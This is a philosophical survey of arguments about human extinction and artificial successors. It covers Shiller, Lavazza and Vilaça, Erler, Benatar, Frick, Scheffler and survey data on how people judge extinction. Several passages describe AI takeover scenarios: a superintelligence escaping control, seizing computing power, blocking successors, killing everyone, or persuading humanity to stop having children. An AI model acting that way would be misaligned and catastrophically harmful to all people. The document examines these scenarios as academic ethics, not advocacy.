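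*People alive now would lose comparatively little.* If each of the eight billion people lost five points of welfare because their families would end, the total one-time loss would be 40 billion points. On a simple sum, the gain in a single later generation would outweigh it. But many parents might put their loss far above five points. Shiller's principle also applies only when the people making the sacrifice lose comparatively little, so his argument weakens if most people want grandchildren more than he assumes.

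### Objections he considers

One objection is that imperfection makes life better, since an achievement means little if failure was impossible. Shiller agrees that good lives need obstacles, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right ones. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that financial security will mean more to them later. If some weaknesses do improve a life, designers could include them, for example by making beings who die, or who long for love and usually fail to find it.

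This resembles the reversal test, and it is a good answer to anyone who defends the present human condition as ideal. But it raises a problem that Habermas would recognize. A man with a gambling problem may blame bad luck or himself, while an artificial man could blame the makers who gave him the problem to enrich his life. Once he knew what they had done, overcoming it might not mean as much to him.

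A second objection is that people could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that our bodies were not made to be easy to repair, and that many traits result from complex interactions between genes and environment that may be impossible to adjust without causing new problems. Building successors from scratch would probably be easier. Shiller adds that even perfected humans would need food, farmland and living space.

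In the example, perfected humans also reach 90, and the artificial world has a higher total only because it has twice as many inhabitants. A person who cares only about how well each life goes would be indifferent between the two worlds. Only someone who also thinks that more good lives make the world better has a reason to replace humans. This person faces the repugnant conclusion, since 200 billion beings at 10 would have a higher total than 20 billion at 90. The claim about resources is also uncertain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than today's AI data centres, although farming and housing add greatly to what a human needs.

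The third objection is that humans, like gorillas and blue whales, add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial beings could differ from one another much more than people do, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He also argues that humans have destroyed much natural diversity, and that a thriving artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature. He adds that a few human communities could survive for diversity's sake.

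These replies don't all fit with the rest of his paper. In a footnote, he calls it about equally plausible that people should eradicate all animal life and use the resources for artificial beings, which would end the suffering of wild animals. That would make it impossible to return the land to its gorillas. If human communities survive, humanity isn't extinct, so the diversity objection succeeds against the thesis as he states it. However, the objection gives little reason for humanity to keep its share of the Earth.

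### Where a sceptic can resist

Shiller admits that some readers will find his conclusion absurd and infer that one of his assumptions must be false. He suggests three they might reject.

People who find his conclusion outrageous could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that anyone could know they had done so. He calls the second objection especially reasonable but considers it precarious, since a discovery about consciousness could refute it.

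They could instead say that human beings have a value nothing can replace. He asks what that value might be if artificial beings can think, love and make art. He considers naturalness, which engineered beings lack by definition, but finds it arbitrary to treat naturalness as a supreme value.

Sceptics could also hold that we owe little to future generations, but Shiller calls this extreme, and few philosophers accept it. They can instead believe that we owe future people a great deal, including a stable climate and decent institutions, while denying that we owe it to anyone to give up our place to beings who would enjoy it more. Similarly, you don't owe your house to a couple just because they would make excellent use of it.

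He could answer that you own the house, whereas future humans don't exist yet and own nothing. That is a fair point about property, but he is asking people alive today to step aside, and their children and projects connect them to the human future.

### Successors as insurance

The online post *Why I am not a successionist* compares the planned replacement of humans to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas become so clever and good that they peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. The post rejects that future, but supports trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) develop this fallback at length. They believe that humans collectively have intrinsic value and should try to survive. If a changing climate or a series of incurable viruses were slowly killing everyone, they would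 want artificial successors to preserve part of that value.

The threat would have to develop slowly enough for people to build successors, and a nuclear war would not leave time for that. People could also build successors in advance and keep them in reserve, but they would then have only a few.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Josie, a girl made seriously ill by a genetic enhancement, has a robot companion called Klara. Josie's mother commissions a perfect likeness of her daughter and asks Klara to learn to impersonate her, in case Josie dies. Some of the robots that Lavazza and Vilaça propose would likewise study a particular person and learn that person's posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. Their makers would load them with a large store of the person's memories, recorded as stories, images, sounds and smells, and would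 infer the person's character from their history rather than from a brain scan. Other robots would start from average human psychology instead of a particular person's, with added knowledge and experiences drawn from outstanding people.

Ishiguro's novel suggests an objection to the plan. Josie recovers, and Klara comes to believe that a copy would have fallen short because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her. After extinction, those people would be gone. There might be robot copies of them too, but whether a copied mother could love a copied daughter depends on what goes on inside the copies.

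### Choosing who is copied

There would not be enough robots for everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to prefer the young, exclude criminals or stop the rich from buying places. If people's value comes from a rich inner life, artists and old people who have experienced a lot might come first, though moral heroes might take priority if goodness matters most. But a society of only kind, submissive Klaras might not cope with a hostile planet.

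They propose an "ultimate algorithm" because people would never agree. The best experts would build this machine-learning system, and the world community would supervise it. It would first choose the traits that all successors should have, probably including rationality and an aversion to harming others, and then the individuals to copy. They concede that people trust democratic procedures more, but point out that a democracy could vote to use the algorithm, as governments already rely on experts for complicated decisions.

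The proposal doesn't settle the disagreement over what counts as a good society, because the people who supply the machine-learning system's examples or goals still have to decide that. The system also has to be tested. Doctors can check an epidemiologist's advice against the number of infections, but nobody has seen an artificial society flourish or fail, and after extinction no human would be there to notice a mistake. Lavazza and Vilaça want the algorithm to work well on cases unlike those in its training data, and every case it faced here would be unlike them.

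They don't expect perfect behaviour from the successors either. Robots that began with no antisocial tendencies could learn them while competing for energy. The robots might also need a programmed lifespan, so that they would keep building new robots rather than leave a fixed population to break down.

### Erler's objections

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, compares creating artificial successors as a fallback to buying an insurance policy. He asks whether it is worth the money and talent, which might do more good if people used them to prevent extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can do both. That is possible, but money spent on successors can't also be spent on preventing extinction.

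Let *e* be the chance of extinction, *d* the amount by which the money would reduce that chance if people spent it on prevention, and *s* the share of humanity's value that the successors could be expected to preserve. Prevention is the better use when

*d* > *e* × *s*.

If extinction is 10% likely and successors would preserve a twentieth of the value, prevention is the better choice if it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point. If extinction is certain, prevention cannot reduce the risk, and successors are worthwhile as long as they would preserve any of the value. Lavazza and Vilaça care most about this second case. "Insurance" is a slightly misleading name for their plan, which is closer to a will, because humans would not survive to benefit from it.

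Erler also doubts that the plan would work if AI itself caused human extinction. A superintelligence that had escaped control might stop people from building successors, especially if, as Bostrom expects, it sought all the computing power for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of completed successors might defeat the superintelligence. Erler answers that people who had built such a network would already have worked out how to make powerful AI safe, and the network could presumably save the humans as well.

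They also suggested that the superintelligence might be a tolerable "super-successor", since humans had made and educated it. They compared it to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. Erler finds this unlikely, because in the standard scenarios the machine is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a perverse way. It might, for example, give everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

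In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça object to the word "rogue", which suggests a dishonest person, and note that an AI built to prevent extinction could go wrong too. Both points are correct, but neither makes successors a useful protection against AI. The second may even be a reason not to prepare them early, because keeping an army of capable robots in reserve creates a danger while everyone is still alive, whereas a dangerous successor built once extinction is under way has few people left to harm.

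### Would anyone survive as a machine?

*Psychological continuity* is a chain of overlapping connections between a person's mental states at different times. You remember some of what you did last year and still hold many of the same beliefs and intentions, and your self of last year was connected in the same way to your self of the year before. According to a well-known theory, this chain makes you the same person over time. It doesn't require unbroken consciousness, since people survive dreamless sleep.

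Erler argues that if a memory or a desire is defined by what it does, whether or not it feels like anything, then an unconscious robot could have your memories and desires. By this theory, the robot could be you, and you could survive the extinction of the human species. Life as such an "AI zombie" could even be good for you if some good things in life, such as knowledge, virtue or getting what you want, don't depend on experience.

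He finds these assumptions unpersuasive, and the robots that Lavazza and Vilaça describe are another reason to doubt them. An actor who studied a dead man's letters and home videos for years might imitate him perfectly, but we wouldn't say the dead man had returned. The robot would learn about you in much the same way. Its makers could also build two copies, which couldn't both be you.

Even if you could survive like this, it might not be worth much. Erler asks who would want extra years as a kind of unaware sleepwalker, even if the sleepwalker became a brilliant pianist or finished a novel that no conscious being would ever read. He also imagines a world run by systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which keep improving at science and the arts while nobody is there to notice. It is hard to see what would be good about such a world.

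Lavazza and Vilaça accept that unconscious robot successors would lack the full value of sentient beings. But they think the robots could act morally without moral feelings, as Klara does when she gives up a component of her body in the hope of saving Josie. The robots could also preserve human knowledge for any extraterrestrials who visited. Above all, they might restart life from chemicals and guide evolution toward beings like us. The robots would then have instrumental value, as a means to something valuable in itself.

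The strongest of these defences is that artificial successors could restart life, but it doesn't justify making copies of people. If the point is to bring back conscious life, humanity needs reliable caretakers for a laboratory and a store of DNA. Those caretakers wouldn't need anyone's childhood memories, and they might abandon the job if they had human ambitions.

Erler concludes that the case would be much stronger for conscious successors. If people really survived as such machines, he would call it a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappeared but its members did not. However, Metzinger wants to ban making conscious machines, and robots stranded on a ruined planet could suffer in many ways. It would also be hard to tell whether the machines were conscious. One proposed test consists of questions about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, and Lavazza and Vilaça admit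 that advanced chatbots could easily pass it.

Lavazza and Vilaça, in their reply to Erler, suggest hybrids that combine computers with brain organoids, which are small laboratory-grown models of the human brain. This might make consciousness more likely. But their original scenario is an Earth where carbon-based life can't survive, and organoids are carbon-based. A shelter that could keep the tissue alive for centuries might also keep some people alive.

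### Glannon's commentary

The philosopher Walter Glannon raised other doubts, including whether successors with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. In reply, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues gave chatbots a personality questionnaire and a series of games that measure trust, fairness and cooperation. GPT-4 behaved much like randomly chosen people from dozens of countries. This supports the claim that a machine can imitate human dispositions, but it doesn't settle Glannon's question, because a system trained on human writing would probably give humanlike answers whether or not it had anything like a human mind.

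Glannon also wondered whether machines that always made the right decision would be superior to us, or would lack the freedom to do wrong that Harris thinks virtue requires. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the successors they propose would be fallible. These successors would start with fewer selfish and aggressive tendencies than humans, but would need enough freedom to cope with an unpredictable world, and nobody can promise that they would build an ideal society.

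Finally, Glannon argued that no neutral standpoint exists from which to choose the successors' values. Lavazza and Vilaça agree, but reply that humanity has made moral progress anyway and that better tools might speed it up. But people made that progress largely by correcting one another. If experts in 1700 had trained an algorithm on the most admired people of their day, it might well have selected slaveholders. Later generations could reject that judgement because they argued about it and could listen to slavery's victims. The successors could improve on their makers only if the algorithm made them able to question its choices, and that would be risky because they might then lose their aversion to harming others.

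Lavazza and Vilaça also have trouble distinguishing their fallback from Shiller's duty. They suggest that conscious successors might achieve a fairer, less violent society, free of illness. If so, Shiller could ask why humanity should wait for a catastrophe before creating them. Lavazza and Vilaça say that human imperfection is no reason to hasten extinction. But they locate human value in consciousness and reason, which their best successors would also have, so they need some other argument for preferring that human beings continue.

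## Whether human extinction is bad apart from the deaths

Everyone now alive will die even if humanity never goes extinct, and many will die painfully and too soon. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that the main difference extinction would make seems to be that no one outlives them, and asks why that matters. Lavazza and Vilaça need an answer to justify preferring humans to conscious successors. The answer also affects how much governments should give up to prevent extinction.

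### Three families of view

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process that people live through, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. This distinction allows three answers. On an *equivalence* view, Being Extinct doesn't matter, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. On a *further-loss* view, Being Extinct is worse than humanity's continuing because something valuable is missing, while on a *pro-extinctionist* view it is better. Nearly all the philosophers in each group agree that killing everyone would be terrible.

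*How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) uses a thought experiment to separate the first two views. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. An equivalence theorist thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad, and that someone who caused both did nothing extra wrong in World B. A further-loss theorist thinks the catastrophe in World B is far worse.

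The example must also assume that both worlds contain the same amount of suffering, because an equivalence theorist counts suffering and would not otherwise call the catastrophes equal. The survivors in World A will grieve and may starve, while people in World B may despair if they know that nobody will come after them.

### Equivalence: nobody is there to lose anything

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends an equivalence view in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Simplified, her argument goes:

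1. An act is wrong only if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it.
2. A person can reject a principle only because of how it would affect individuals.
3. Nothing affects a person who never exists.
4. So nobody can reject a principle because it would leave future people unborn.

She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilization and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. A contractualist can accept only the last two. Killing everyone would therefore be a terrible wrong, but if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, the last generation would do nothing wrong.

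Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the third premise. They argue that nothing inherent in contractualism prevents possible people from having an "existential" claim, a claim to be brought into existence. But if possible people had such claims, a couple who stopped at two children would need to justify that choice to the third child they never had. There would also be nobody whose claim they had ignored, because that child would never exist.

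Finneron-Burns's conclusion is narrower than it first appears. Even if the last generation were blameless, its childlessness could still be a loss.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that the human species will end whatever anyone does, since the stars will eventually burn out. Some generation must therefore be the last, and its projects will stop unfinished. According to Handfield, in *A good exit*, Lenman compares the last generation's dismay to the feelings of people who had planned on having children and then discover that they can't. Because some generation suffers this loss in every possible history, Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal standpoint, "it makes no very obvious difference" when it happens. People can reasonably mind being the last generation, but only because it is their own.

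Handfield answers that the reasons don't cancel out, because postponing extinction helps the people who would otherwise have been last and harms nobody. The people who become last instead would not have existed without the postponement. So whenever extinction approaches, there is a reason to put it off.

Another objection to Lenman's argument compares extinction with individual death. Everyone dies once, but it matters a great deal whether a person dies at 8 or at 80, because of the years in between. Lenman could reply that the same person enjoys those extra years, whereas no one lives through all the extra centuries of a species. That is true, but many people would each live through part of them. His argument works if extinction is bad only because of what it does to the last generation, which further-loss theorists deny.

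### Further loss: Parfit, Scheffler and Frick

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to find the difference between peace and the first war greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the second difference was much greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild civilization, whose history might only just have begun.

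With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. Let *F* be the number of people who would live after a recovery, and *w* the badness of losing one such life, compared with one death. The second difference is greater when

*w* × *F* > 7.84 billion.

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. If that estimate is right, Parfit is right as long as *w* is more than about one in 64,000, so anyone who thinks that unborn people matter even slightly will probably have to agree with him. But if *w* is zero, as a strict person-affecting view implies, the number of future people makes no difference.

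Measuring the loss as a sum of happiness also faces objections, including one from the philosopher Owen Clifton in an abstract published by Queen's University. He argues that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, even though a large enough dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. His paper is about whether the value of rational activity explains the loss better.

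Samuel Scheffler's argument concerns how humanity's extinction would affect people now alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also used P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early in either case, but Scheffler still expected many people to lose interest in looking for a cure for cancer, writing books or improving society. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's disappearance is a "far greater threat" to our ability to find other things important than our own deaths are.

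This is plausible for research that takes generations, but less so for eating a good meal or comforting a friend. It is also odd evidence for a further-loss view, because an equivalence theorist can count the suffering of people who lose heart before the end as part of the harm of Going Extinct. Handfield thinks such losses are the most powerful reason to prolong the species, but he points out that they fall mainly on the last few generations. If humanity abandoned philosophy tomorrow, living philosophers would lose more than Plato would. Cholbi argues that people can rationally hope for humanity to continue without sharing Scheffler's view of what makes things valuable.

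Scheffler's second argument does support a further-loss view. He thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Someone who values friendship, singing and jokes therefore has a reason to regret a world without them, even if nobody is left to miss them. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's similar idea that extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. On that view, extinction might be a small loss once the business was finished.

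Johann Frick argued in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. The right response to something with final value is often to preserve it, which does not require making as much of it as possible. Someone who values tigers can want the species to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible. Similarly, Frick can value humanity's survival without wanting as many people as possible, so he need not accept the repugnant conclusion. He can also agree with Finneron-Burns that possible people have no claim to exist.

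In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo objects that the value of humanity's existence can conflict with the welfare of future people. If every later generation would live in misery, humanity's final value would still be a reason to create those generations. Frick can answer that the misery outweighs this reason, but he then needs to explain how much misery would be enough, and the comparison with tigers doesn't help him do so.

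It is also unclear what would have to survive. *‘Humanity’*, a later paper by Finneron-Burns, describes a scenario of Frick's in which human beings continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that an earlier one existed. The species would survive without much of what people hope to preserve.

### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar would have humanity die out, because he thinks that having children is always wrong. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he bases this mainly on four claims:

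1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Benatar then compares a person's life with her never having existed. Her life contains some pain, which is bad, and never existing would have avoided it, which is good. Her life also contains pleasure, but its absence would not have been bad because nobody would have missed it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over her life and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that the sooner humanity stops reproducing, the better.

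The best support for the asymmetry is how much it explains. Most people think it is wrong to have a child who will suffer terribly, but not wrong to choose not to have a happy one. We are sorry to hear that people on a distant island are suffering, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one.

The usual objection is that the third and fourth claims apply different standards. If it matters that nobody exists to miss the pleasure, it should also matter that nobody exists to enjoy the relief from pain, and then the absence of pain is not good either. If it doesn't matter, the absence of pleasure should count as bad. Under either consistent standard, a happy life is better than non-existence or not comparable with it. The common judgements about children also have a simpler explanation, since a miserable child would have a complaint and a child who never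 exists can't have one.

Benatar's argument also implies that eighty years of joy with a single pinprick would be worse than never existing. He accepts this, and compares existing to being a person who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and never existing to being a person who never falls ill. The first person's ability to recover quickly is no advantage over the second, who doesn't need it. However, recovery is valuable only because illness is bad, whereas people want music and friendship even when nothing is wrong with them.

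A weaker asymmetry is also a problem for equivalence theorists. Suppose that happy future lives don't count in favour of a future, but miserable ones count against it. If one in a hundred of the next ten billion people would have a life not worth living, there would be 100 million reasons to end the species, and the happy lives would provide no reason to continue it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has tried to discredit the asymmetry about having children, but Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that McMahan's two most compelling arguments don't succeed. An equivalence theorist who wants to avoid Benatar's conclusion must therefore either ignore future misery or explain what can offset it.

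Other people favour extinction for the sake of animals and ecosystems, whereas Shiller favours it because he wants better beings to take humanity's place.

### Four ways to end

The three families agree about some endings and disagree sharply about others.

| How humanity ends | Equivalence | Further loss | Pro-extinctionist (Benatar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills everyone violently | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Terrible for the same reasons, and much worse because of the lost future | A terrible crime, although no more people will suffer afterwards |
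| Everyone dies suddenly and painlessly | Very bad if a painless death harms the person who dies | Very bad, even if it doesn't | Wrong, because it kills people who want to live |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | Not bad, unless the last people suffer | Very bad, though perhaps nobody acts wrongly | The right way to end |
| Conscious successors gradually replace humans | Not bad, if people accept it freely and nobody suffers | Depends on what is valuable | No improvement, if the successors can suffer |

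Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, since we are not there to experience it. An equivalence theorist who agreed would have no objection to the second ending, which would also leave no bereaved relatives. If only 99% of people died in the same painless way, the survivors would grieve and struggle to feed themselves, so this theorist would have to call that outcome worse than everyone dying. Handfield rejects Epicurus's reasoning because death can deprive a person of a good future whether or not she notices.

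In the third case, the last generation would grow old with nobody to nurse them, so even voluntary extinction would probably involve some suffering. If a superintelligence talked everyone into it, much would depend on whether its arguments were honest. Further-loss theorists would regret the result either way. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", and Kellis and Torres worry that health workers who agreed with him might restrict contraception. The further-loss view doesn't require this, because a person can think an outcome is very bad and still deny that anyone may force people to have children to prevent it.

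The fourth case divides the further-loss family. If the loss consists of happy lives, successors who live happily make up for it, and the outcome may even be an improvement. If the loss consists of unfinished business, it depends on whether they take up the same business. If humanity itself has final value, its end is a loss however happy the successors are. Frick's view therefore supplies what the earlier comparison with Shiller lacked, a reason to keep some humans even when artificial beings could use the last 1% of resources better. (Kellis and Torres avoid this problem by counting humanity as extinct only if it leaves no successors.)

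### How much to give up

These disagreements affect how much people should sacrifice to limit AI. Suppose that a measure lowers the chance of violent extinction by *c*. There are *N* people alive, *F* more would live later, and *w* is again the weight of each of those later lives. If the same money could save *S* lives in some other way, the measure is worth its cost when

*c* × (*N* + *w* × *F*) > *S*.

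Kellis and Torres report that Toby Ord recommends spending 1% of the world's income on reducing existential risk, which came to about $1 trillion in 2023. If other programmes could save one life for every $100,000, an illustrative figure, the same money would save ten million people.

On an equivalence view, *w* is zero, and with 8.2 billion people alive the measure must cut the risk of extinction by about one chance in 820 to be justified. If future people count fully, a cut of one in 11,000 is enough with 100 billion of them, and one in 50 million with Sagan's 500 trillion. An equivalence theorist can therefore support limits on AI that require large sacrifices if the danger is fairly large and the limits work, while a further-loss theorist may support them even if they barely reduce the risk.

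Kellis and Torres think longtermism could lead much of the health workforce to abandon patients and work on the distant future. That follows only if the extra workers would reduce the risk of extinction, and most nurses couldn't do much to make a superintelligence safer. But the worry is reasonable, because when *F* is enormous, a project can seem to do more good than a hospital even if the argument that it slightly reduces the risk is poor.

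Two things can weaken the further-loss case for strict limits. Handfield notes that even theories that favour large populations imply that it is better to avoid a sufficiently wretched future population, and he thinks such a future becomes more likely the longer humanity lasts. If a limit on AI prevented extinction but left people under a permanent tyranny, *w* could be negative. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015) argues that gains to present people can also compensate for a lost future. If AI gave each of the 8.2 billion people alive the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example and nobody lived after them, they would have 11.5 trillion years in total, compared with eight trillion for a further 100 billion people who each lived for 80 years. The gain would be trivial, however, compared with the loss of Sagan's 500 trillion people.

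For a pro-extinctionist, *w* is always negative. If *w* is minus one tenth and *F* is 100 billion, *N* + *w* × *F* is below zero, and the formula implies that preventing a massacre does harm. Benatar avoids this conclusion because he forbids killing people to bring about a better outcome. He can support strict limits on a machine that might murder everyone, but he has no reason to try to prevent a voluntary extinction. His objection to the massacre rests entirely on the rule against killing, so a pro-extinctionist who gave up that rule would be dangerous.

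Someone who measures loss in happy lives has little reason to make sacrifices to limit machine intelligence if the limits would only prevent happy successors from peacefully replacing humans. Frick would still have a reason, and so would Jonas, whose imperative was to preserve genuine human life.

### Vilaça's reply to Torres

Murilo Vilaça criticized Torres's treatment of extinction by superintelligence in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, published in March 2026. Torres had claimed that bioethicists had not examined the subject adequately and that philosophers lacked a robust framework for it. Vilaça first replied that such a claim needs a proper review of earlier work. He searched Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" and found 259 results, or 174 when he added "ethics".

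Those totals don't show that anyone had answered Torres's question, since a paper can contain all of these words and be about something else. But Vilaça is right that whoever claims there is a gap in the literature has the burden of proving it. He also objects that Torres uses only two texts, both by Bostrom, to represent transhumanists, and declares a "consensus view" with little support. These criticisms weaken Torres's claims about who believes what, but the framework could be useful even if it were not new.

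Vilaça's objection that Torres groups unlike views together is more serious. In a footnote, Torres suggested that versions of transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements might count as "pro-extinctionist" because some of their members would welcome posthumans in place of *Homo sapiens*. Yet many longtermists think extinction is the worst thing that could happen, which is a further-loss view. The same person could then belong to two opposed families, depending on what "human" means. Torres could fix this by asking separately about the end of *Homo sapiens* and the end of humans and all worthy successors. The further-loss family would still include people who disagree about replacement, as the table shows.

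He also finds it unclear why these three positions are the main ones. They cover the possibilities because, if we set aside how extinction happens, the world without humans can be worse than if humanity had continued, better, or neither. A person may still think that which of these is true depends on what the future would have been like.

Finally, Vilaça objects to the word "eugenics". Torres cited Vilaça and Lavazza's paper on artificial successors as an example of "digital eugenics", and elsewhere described digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça has a personal interest in this dispute, but he is right that the label is unfair to his paper, which proposed successors only as a fallback. The framework works just as well without the label.

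He grants that the overview may be a useful introduction to the debate. He also suspects that Torres is captivated by the idea of superintelligence, but people can ask whether an outcome would be bad without first deciding how likely it is.

### What people say when asked

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction about most people. In the first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. Later studies tested whether people thought it was *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The studies used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

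They randomly gave other participants different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that survivors could go on to have a long future, which extinction would prevent. A fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of those with the expected ranking who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

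| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 students and 71 people recruited through effective altruist and existential risk groups. Among the British and American adults, every increase over the original version was statistically significant except the American result for sterility, which narrowly missed significance. The increase among the students was significant, but the increase among the 71 people from those groups was not.

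Parfit was right that most people don't find human extinction uniquely bad, at least until someone reminds them of its long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues think this is because the public focuses on the immediate victims and neglects those consequences. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This might mean that people come to share Parfit's view that it is when they think harder, but it could also reflect some other difference between high and low scorers.

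The table leaves out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. They made up 17% of the British participants who saw the original version and 34% of the students. Some of them may have been pro-extinctionists who preferred a world with no people to a ruined one, so the experiments don't reliably show how common that view is.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The share answering "bad" was lower than in 2019, possibly because the earlier question offered only "bad" and "not bad". They did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%, but their participants considered the loss of all human progress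 one of the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad, and on average thought it would be bad even without suffering. These findings fit a further-loss view better than an equivalence view.

These results can't settle which view is true, because a majority can be wrong about morality. British participants also became more than twice as likely to agree with Parfit after reading a few sentences about the future, so a philosopher who appeals to common sense has to say whether she means people's first reaction or what they think after reading those sentences. The results are better evidence about Scheffler's claims, which are partly predictions about how people would feel. But a questionnaire about hypothetical catastrophes can't show whether people would stop looking for a cure for cancer.

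Governments might also use such surveys to learn what the public would accept, but they would need to interpret the answers carefully. The median American in one of the 2026 studies wanted 11% of the world's income spent on reducing the risk of extinction, eleven times what Ord recommends. In another, Americans ranked that goal below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

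## Who counts as human, and whether favouring humans is a prejudice

The people who answered those surveys presumably pictured the end of people like themselves. Philosophers who write about the survival of "humanity" often mean something broader, so two of them can agree that humanity should survive but disagree about whether that requires anyone with a human body to survive.

### Agreeing on a word

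On the narrowest reading, humanity is *Homo sapiens*. The definition that Jecker and colleagues borrowed from Bostrom and Ćirković refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill take a middle position in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", using "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or aren't biological. The table shows whether humanity survives on each reading.

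| What happens | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Humans and descendants of comparable moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| People evolve into a new species with similar minds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious machines peacefully take humanity's place | No | Yes | Yes, if they count as descendants |
| An unconscious superintelligence kills everyone and flourishes | No | Yes, read literally | No, if moral status requires consciousness |
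| A virus kills everyone and no machines remain | No | No | No |

The readings differ on everything except the virus. A campaigner who wants to keep machines from replacing people could therefore sign a statement that humanity must survive, and so could an engineer who wants to build worthy successors.

The same ambiguity affects interviews. The columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure, and Thiel hesitated. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* points out that Thiel later mentioned uploading our minds to computers, which is different from building a successor species. Someone who thinks that an uploaded person is still a person could answer yes to Douthat while expecting no human bodies to remain.

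### When a machine could be one of us

Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that who "we" are depends on what kind of thing a person is. *Animalists* hold that each of us is a biological organism. Supporters of the *psychological approach* hold that each of us is a mind. They appeal to brain transplants. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people would say you had changed bodies.

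For an animalist, a computer can never be one of us, so we have died out in a world containing only computers. But suppose the environment became so poisonous that people gradually replaced everything except their brains with machinery, and planned to grow new bodies later. An animalist would have to call this extinction, even if everyone kept their memories and friendships. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

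On the psychological approach, whether a machine could be one of us depends on what consciousness requires. If it requires living tissue, only a partly biological machine could qualify, but if the right pattern of activity is enough, an ordinary computer could too. The approach also adds a threat to human survival, since an event that erased everyone's memories might end us all even if our bodies stayed alive.

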